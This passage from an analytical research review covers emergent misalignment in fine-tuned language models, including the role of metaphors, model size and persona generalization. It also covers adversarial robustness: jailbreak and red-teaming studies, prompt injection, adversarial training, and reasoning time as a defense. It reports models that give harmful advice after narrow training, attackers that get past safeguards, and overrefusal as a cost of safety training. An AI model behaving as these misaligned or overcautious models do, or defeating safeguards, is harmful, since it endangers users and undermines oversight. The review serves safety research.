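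The experiment is therefore evidence that narrow training can disturb unrelated answers, but not that a model generalizes from sports to politics. A third copy trained on randomly chosen teams would show how much any such training changes the ratings. Asking the original model to guess the politics of a Southern team's fans would test whether it had learned the association. The experiment used only one model size, so it can't show whether capability matters.

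### Training on poetry

Hu and colleagues propose that metaphors help harmful behavior spread from one subject to another. In their illustration, a model trained on harmful medical advice that uses the metaphor "bypass", which literally means to go around an obstacle, later gives harmful security advice. The training strengthened a feature in the model related to evading detection or controls, an idea that applies in both fields.

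In their first experiment, they continued pre-training two models on 42,700 poems, which contain many metaphors, and then trained the models on harmful advice in one field. For comparison, they trained other copies on only the harmful advice. They tested the models on questions about other fields and on TruthfulQA. Another model graded the answers on a five-point scale of harm, and the table shows the share of answers in the top two categories.

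| Model | Test | Without poetry | With poetry | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion | TruthfulQA | 13.5% | 45.0% | 31.5 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | Security | 24.5% | 53.8% | 29.3 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | Legal | 23.8% | 60.4% | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek's Llama, 8 billion | TruthfulQA | 34.5% | 49.5% | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek's Llama, 8 billion | Security | 7.0% | 16.4% | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek's Llama, 8 billion | Medical | 24.4% | 33.8% | 9.4 |

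Poetry clearly made a difference, but it differs from ordinary text in more than its metaphors. To isolate the effect of the metaphors, the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model on the same poems with the metaphors masked. Harmful answers about security rose from 7.0% to 12.9%, compared with 16.4% when the metaphors were left in. Harmful answers to medical questions rose from 24.4% to 28.5%, compared with 33.8%. Roughly half of the effect therefore remained without the detected metaphors. Some of the effect could also come from further training on any text, because the comparison copies had no extra pre-training. Training another copy on the same amount of plain prose would test this.

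### Masking the metaphors in harmful advice

In the second, more direct experiment, the researchers found 49,772 metaphors in about 19,000 harmful medical answers and masked them in one version of the data. In a control version, they masked the same number of tokens at random. The last column gives the reduction as a share of the control's rate.

| Model | Test | Random tokens masked | Metaphors masked | Reduction in points | Relative reduction |
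|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion | Security | 47.1% | 28.8% | 18.3 | 39% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | Legal | 28.0% | 19.3% | 8.7 | 31% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | TruthfulQA | 18.3% | 15.7% | 2.6 | 14% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Legal | 13.3% | 10.7% | 2.6 | 20% |
| DeepSeek's Llama, 8 billion | Security | 37.0% | 35.2% | 1.8 | 5% |
| DeepSeek's Llama, 8 billion | Legal | 47.0% | 44.2% | 2.8 | 6% |
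| DeepSeek's Llama, 8 billion | TruthfulQA | 50.8% | 46.0% | 4.8 | 9% |

The random control rules out the simplest objection, that masking any words at all would weaken the harmful training. But random tokens include many words like "the" and "of", while metaphors are often verbs and nouns that are central to a sentence's meaning. Masking "bypass" may remove harmful content as well as a metaphor. A stricter control would mask literal verbs and nouns. The program that found the metaphors was also unreliable. In a test against human annotations, only 49% of the words it marked were metaphors, and it found only 45% of the real ones.

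Metaphors also seemed to help when the researchers tried to undo the damage. They trained the misaligned 32-billion-parameter model on ten examples of good medical advice. With random tokens masked, 16.5% of its answers in other fields were still in the worst category, compared with 24.5% with metaphors masked. With 100 examples, the difference was only 1.5 points. If this is right, metaphors help a model apply whatever it learns in one field to another, whether harmful or useful, as one would expect if both kinds of generalization share a mechanism.

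### Are larger models more sensitive to metaphors?

Hu and colleagues conclude that metaphors have a stronger influence on larger models. The best evidence is the comparison within the Qwen3 family, since it separates the effect of size from differences between families. Masking metaphors reduced harmful answers by 8.7 points in the larger model and 2.6 points in the smaller one. But the smaller model gave fewer harmful answers to begin with, so it had less room to improve. Relative to the starting rates, the reductions were 31% and 20%, a much narrower gap.

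That gap could also be due to chance. The two reductions differ by 6.1 points. If each model answered 400 legal questions, as in the main experiment, the margin of error is about 6 points for the larger model's reduction, 4.5 for the smaller one's, and 7 for the difference between them. These margins are calculated as if all the answers were independent, and comparing the models question by question might be more precise.

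The other comparisons are harder to interpret because the models differ in family and training as well as size. In the poetry experiment, the 32-billion-parameter model was trained on the harmful advice for ten passes and the 8-billion-parameter one for only two. In the masking experiment, the counts were 20 and ten. The paper doesn't state the number for the small Qwen3 model, but reports that the researchers generally used fewer passes for small models to avoid overfitting. It also describes the harmful data in the poetry experiment inconsistently. The text describes medical advice for both models, while the table lists legal advice for the smaller one, which makes more sense because its tests included medical questions.

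In the larger model, the share of harmful answers about security rose with the number of training passes, from 2.3% after one pass to 11.4% after five, 24.5% after ten and 47.1% after 20. Models trained for different numbers of passes could therefore differ greatly in this share even if size had no effect.

The larger model didn't always show the larger effect. On TruthfulQA, masking metaphors removed 4.8 points in DeepSeek's Llama model and 2.6 in the larger Qwen3 model. On security questions, poetry multiplied the rate of harmful answers by 2.2 in the larger model and 2.3 in the smaller one.

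The original version of Qwen3-32B found the metaphors, graded the answers and served as the larger model in the experiments. A model might judge its own style of writing differently from another model's, but a check by hand makes this less of a concern. The researchers graded 100 responses from each masking condition themselves, and put 66 from the random condition and 37 from the metaphor condition in the top two categories of harm. Qwen3-32B put 54 and 42 there, so it seems to have understated the effect of masking metaphors. The hand-graded results aren't broken down by model size, so they can't rule out that the grader treated large and small models differently.

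### Does misalignment spread further in larger models?

Other experiments give more support to the idea that model size affects emergent misalignment in general. Betley and colleagues report that emergent misalignment was nearly absent in weaker recent models but appeared in about 20% of responses from GPT-4o and about 50% from GPT-4.1.

Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then measured how much worse the first behaved. This gap tended to be larger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67, or 0.90 when the models were trained on harmful medical advice instead of insecure code. Only two open models became misaligned in both runs of the insecure code experiment, and both had more than 200 billion parameters.

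The largest models strongly influence the code result. Two of the 13 models are versions of the same DeepSeek model, and Schreiber and Goldstein had to use an outside estimate for GPT-4o's size. Size also doesn't explain all the differences between models. Both DeepSeek versions have 671 billion parameters, but the gap on a ten-point scale was 3.74 in the assistant and 1.82 in the base model. Schreiber and Goldstein also describe research by Dickson and colleagues in which, among models below 32 billion parameters, larger ones were if anything less misaligned, though that trend wasn't statistically significant.

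A similar trend may exist without any training. Hu and colleagues describe experiments by Afonin and colleagues in which as few as 64 harmful examples in a prompt made leading models misaligned on other subjects, and larger models were more susceptible. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, examples of medical and security advice made 2% to 17% of responses misaligned, but examples of insecure code had no effect.

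A larger model could become more misaligned in two ways. It could learn the narrow behavior more thoroughly, or the same amount of narrow learning could spread further. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, separate these two possibilities. They trained five models from four families on unsafe or flattering answers in one field, under many different settings, and compared how often the behavior appeared in that field and in others. The two rates approximately followed

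Φ⁻¹(rate in other field) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in training field)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It turns 16%, 50% and 84% into about −1, 0 and 1. The slope β describes how strongly changes in the training field carry over to the other field. For example, if α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, those three rates in the training field correspond to about 14%, 31% and 54% in the other field.

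For each pair of fields, models of different sizes and families fell close to the same line. For unsafe medical and do-it-yourself advice, the line accounted for 97% of the variation. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so a model that spread the behavior less had usually also learned it less. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) similarly found no strong training runs that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better in general. Schreiber and Goldstein, by contrast, could often avoid misalignment from insecure code by stopping training early, after the model had learned an average of 93% of the task. The findings may be compatible, because a rise from 93% to 99.9% is larger on the probit scale than a rise from 50% to 93%.

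The shared line suggests another explanation for the metaphor results. The 32-billion-parameter model may have learned the harmful medical advice more thoroughly during its extra passes, which would make it give more harmful answers in other fields even if it were no more sensitive to metaphors. Hu and colleagues don't report how often each model gave harmful medical answers after training, so their results can't distinguish this explanation from greater sensitivity to metaphors.

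But the line doesn't rule out an effect of size, because the five models have only 7 to 14 billion parameters, far below the 200 billion at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent misalignment from code. One exception to the line was OLMo-3-7B, whose slope from extreme sports to medical advice was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. When the researchers predicted the unsafe behavior of a model they had left out, the typical error was about 10 points.

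The slope can also depend on which layers are trained. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers on unsafe medical advice, the slope for do-it-yourself advice was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Among pairs of runs that both gave unsafe answers at least half the time in the training field, training the last layers lowered the rate of unsafe answers in other fields by a median of 28 points. For flattery, the choice of layers made little difference.

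A better test of whether size makes models more sensitive to metaphors would train models of several sizes from one family until they gave harmful medical answers equally often, and then compare them in other fields. It would mask metaphors in one version of the training data and equally important literal words in another. It would also use the same grader throughout, because grading standards vary widely. Mukherjee and colleagues' grader rated 25.4% of about 547,000 responses unsafe, but only 4.3% of the same responses were misaligned by the standard from the original insecure code experiments.

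## Capability and resistance to deliberate manipulation

A person who mentions liking yellow usually isn't trying to get the answer "school bus driver", but an attacker can try many inputs and keep whichever one makes the model break its rules. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep to its task or rules despite such attempts. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attacker gets the wrong or forbidden response. Because the attacker can choose which input to use, a model that resists almost every input may still be easy to manipulate.

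Many attacks include instructions or false claims, so they aren't purely indirect cues. But resisting them also requires a model to recognize what an input is for and to judge whether it should affect the response.

### An older conflict between accuracy and robustness

Research on image classifiers gave an early reason to expect that better models would be easier to manipulate. Changes too small for people to see could make an accurate classifier confidently wrong, and training it to resist them often lowered its accuracy on unaltered images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this conflict is unavoidable for some kinds of data.

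In their example, a classifier must predict whether a label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, each leaning only slightly toward the label. Suppose there are 10,000, each with a mean of 0.03 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature alone is correct about 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 is correct about 99.9% of the time.

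Now suppose an attacker can shift every feature by 0.06. The weak features then average 0.03 in the wrong direction, and a classifier that relies on them is right only about 0.1% of the time. The same shift barely changes the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature stays at 95% with or without the attack. The theorem generalizes this. If the strong feature is right with probability p, and a classifier's ordinary error rate is at most δ, its accuracy under attack is at most

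δ × p / (1 − p)

With p at 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary data can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

The weak features resemble indirect cues, because each is slightly informative and training for accuracy alone rewards using them all. But the result doesn't transfer directly to language models. The attacker in the theorem slightly changes every number in the input, whereas text consists of separate words, and replacing one can change the meaning. The conflict also comes from the invented data, in which no feature is both reliable and hard to alter. Text may contain better evidence, since a person who wants harmful help has to somehow convey what they want.

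In language models, robustness more often conflicts with helpfulness, because a model can resist manipulation by refusing too many requests. OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy training led to overrefusal when it left out exercises that penalized unnecessary refusals.

### Size, training and computation

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the tasks were classification, such as detecting spam. The researchers counted only questions that a model had answered correctly before the attack, so ordinary errors didn't count as successful attacks.

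Size alone didn't reliably make models harder to attack. When Pythia models judged whether film reviews were positive, one automated attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and size made no clear difference on a task about word length. Larger Qwen2.5 assistants did consistently resist harmful requests better. Those assistants had received safety training, and Howe and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from it.

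Adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacked examples paired with the right answers, had a much clearer effect. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in the image research. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. They also kept more of their protection when the attack changed slightly, though no model was reliably protected against a very different attack.

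Howe and colleagues also compared what attackers and defenders gain from extra computation. For each model size, the computation an attacker needed for a 2% success rate grew more slowly than the computation used for adversarial training. For example, if attack computation grew as training computation to the power of 0.8, a defender who used ten times as much would force the attacker to use only about 6.3 times as much. Larger models shifted this balance toward the defender. If the trend continues, attacking a large enough model would take more computation than defending it, but this extrapolates far beyond the models tested, which had at most 12 billion parameters.

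The effect of size also depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested two attacks on three Qwen2.5 assistants, one that needs a lot of computation and one that needs little, with at most ten attempts per harmful request. The last two columns show the average computation, in trillions of operations, that an attacker used to reach a 50% success rate.

| Parameters | Success, heavy attack | Success, cheap attack | Computation, heavy attack | Computation, cheap attack |
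|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 99% | 20 | 8 |
| 3 billion | 81% | 98% | 174 | 13 |
| 7 billion | 73% | 94% | 400 | 23 |

A study would conclude that size gives real protection if it used only the heavy attack, but would find almost no protection if it used only the light one. The rise in computation also overstates the gain in resistance, because a larger model takes more computation to run even if it resists no better.

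Training made a larger difference than size did against the light attack. When the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model was tested at four stages of its training, the attack succeeded on every request to the base model, 50% after the first stage of post-training, 67% after the second and 90% after the third. Extra safety training on a small Qwen3 model lowered the success rate of an attack run by another language model from 98% to 75%, but raised that of the heavy attack from 36% to 67%. Developers therefore can't assume that the last stage of training produces the most robust model, or that training against one kind of attack helps with another.

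### When the target outranks the attacker

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models attack each other in more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 targets in all. The attackers used four automated methods and had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers measured capability by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, the broad exam used in the experiment with made-up words.

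Attacks succeeded more often with more capable attackers and less often against more capable targets. The strongest attacker scored about 62% on the exam. The highest success rate against targets fell gradually as their scores approached that level, then sharply once they passed it. A curve based on the targets' scores accounted for 83% of the variation in their vulnerability, but only after the researchers excluded four early Llama models.

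The three sizes of Llama 2 and the smallest Llama 3 were much more robust than their capability scores predicted. Llama 2 is also known for refusing harmless requests, and the Llama 3 model seems to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. These exceptions are good evidence that training can outweigh capability, so a fit that excludes them overstates how much capability matters.

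For each target, the researchers then modeled how success depends on the difference in capability:

logit(success rate) = k × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] + b

Here logit(x) is the logarithm of x / (1 − x), and the typical values were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. The table applies this formula to an attacker that never improves and to one that always matches the target.

| Target's score | Success of an attacker fixed at 62% | Success of an equally capable attacker |
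|---|---|---|
| 40% | 68% | 31% |
| 62% | 31% | 31% |
| 80% | 9% | 31% |
| 90% | 2% | 31% |

An evaluator who kept using the same attacker would see its success rate fall from 68% to 2% and might conclude that the newest model was almost impossible to manipulate. But the formula predicts no improvement against an equally capable attacker, whose success rate would stay at 31%. That exact figure isn't reliable, since model families differed, but this study does have the same problem. The leading closed models it tested all scored higher than every attacker, so the attackers' low success rates don't show how well those models would resist an equal.

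Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human attackers will also become less effective once models surpass them. They acknowledge that people can learn from one success and apply it elsewhere, which their automated attackers didn't do. A weaker model trained specifically to attack might also do better than expected from its exam score. Capability is also hard to separate from safety training, because newer targets tend to be more capable and may have better safety training.

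### How average resistance can hide a weakness

Wu, Mei and colleagues (*You Know What I'm Saying*, 2024) found a contrary trend in three model families. The larger models gave harmful answers to indirectly expressed requests more often, while refusal rates stayed roughly flat.

Both trends can hold at once, because small models are protected from indirect requests that they don't understand. As comprehension improves, those requests become usable, even if the model's judgment improves as well. Here is an example with invented figures:

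| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a harmful answer to a plain request | 50% | 20% |
| Understands an indirect request | 20% | 95% |
| Gives a harmful answer once it understands | 90% | 60% |
| Gives a harmful answer to an indirect request | 18% | 57% |
| Average when 90% of requests are plain | 47% | 24% |

The large model is better at judging both kinds of request, and its average rate of harmful answers is about half the small model's. But an attacker who picks the more effective kind of request succeeds 57% of the time against the large model, compared with 50% against the small one. A lower average with a slightly higher worst case could occur if capabilities generalize further than safety training, as one version of the argument for stronger cues predicts.

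To be safer than the small model in both respects, the large model in this example would have to give harmful answers to fewer than 19% of the indirect requests it understood, assuming it understood 95% of them.

### Reasoning time as a defense

Reasoning for longer gives a model more chance to notice attempted manipulation. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. On tasks with a clear right answer, the attacks' success rate usually fell toward zero as the models reasoned for longer, although the researchers hadn't trained the models against these attacks.

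On some math tasks, attacks succeeded more often when the model reasoned a little more, then less often as it reasoned further. Zaremba and colleagues think that with very little reasoning, the model couldn't work out the pattern the attacker wanted it to follow. Because this happened within one model, differences in size or training can't explain it. This is some of the most direct evidence that a model can be most susceptible when it understands an input well enough to follow it but hasn't yet reasoned enough to reject it.

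The researchers also had 40 people try to make o1-preview break its rules at five levels of reasoning. The participants did not know which level they faced. The researchers then tested each level with 80 inputs that had succeeded at the other levels.

| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts before a success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
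| Inputs from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The lowest reasoning level was clearly the weakest. For inputs from other levels, the margins of error are about ±9 to 11 points, so the top three levels are indistinguishable on that measure. People still succeeded at every level, and more reasoning mostly made them work harder.

More reasoning made no clear difference when an automated attacker could reword requests for harmful information. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between their scoring and the model's rules, because rewording often produced a request that the model could reasonably answer. Although reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule, it can't determine which requests an unclear rule should cover.

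*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division in 12 open models. Raising the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of unrelated instructions that QwQ-32B correctly ignored from about 35% to 75%. The prompts had told the models to ignore such instructions, which gave them an explicit rule to check against while reasoning. On harmful requests, however, Qwen3-8B's refusal rate stayed near 70% at every limit.

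The gains reversed when the researchers also counted what models wrote in their reasoning. By that measure, robustness to stray instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% in a 14-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek R1. Small risks add up as reasoning gets longer. If each token has a 0.01% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe token is about 1% in 100 tokens and 80% in 16,000. This is a serious problem if the reasoning reveals a secret to the attacker. It matters less if the model only considers a stray instruction and then rejects it, which can be a sign of good judgment.

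How much reasoning protects a model may also depend on how robust the model already is. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) compared three image-reading models with different amounts of adversarial training. They altered images to make the models give a chosen response, then told the models to disregard misleading text in the images. The warning made the most robust model much harder to attack, had little effect on the middle one and gave the least robust one no protection. A model has to represent an attacked input well enough to apply a rule to it. These attacks used images, which are closer than text to the setting of the 2018 theorem.

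### What tests of leading models have found

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers leading models released up to October 2025. The institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. In tests of biological misuse on two models released six months apart, this took an expert 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for the other. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, and progress elsewhere was more limited.

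The UK AI Security Institute also compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), compared with 83% in Panfilov and colleagues' fit. Differences between the studies may explain part of this gap. The institute analyzed a selection of attacks by people, whereas Panfilov and colleagues used automated attackers that were all weaker than the best targets. The institute's leading models also covered a narrower range of capability than Panfilov and colleagues' sample, which included very small models. A narrower range usually weakens a correlation. The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort developers put into their defenses.

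A model's measured resistance to manipulation still depends on the choice of attacker. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests, and three other models checked every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks and almost completely withstood fixed ways of disguising a request. Most of the attacks that succeeded adapted to the models' responses, so a test with only fixed disguises would have made both models look nearly invulnerable.

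Anthropic's own tests don't show a steady improvement from one model to the next either. Some concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark, but was broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in overall vulnerability to attacks on AI agents. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. In Anthropic's coding tests related to cybersecurity, it also refused malicious requests much more reliably, but refused more legitimate ones.
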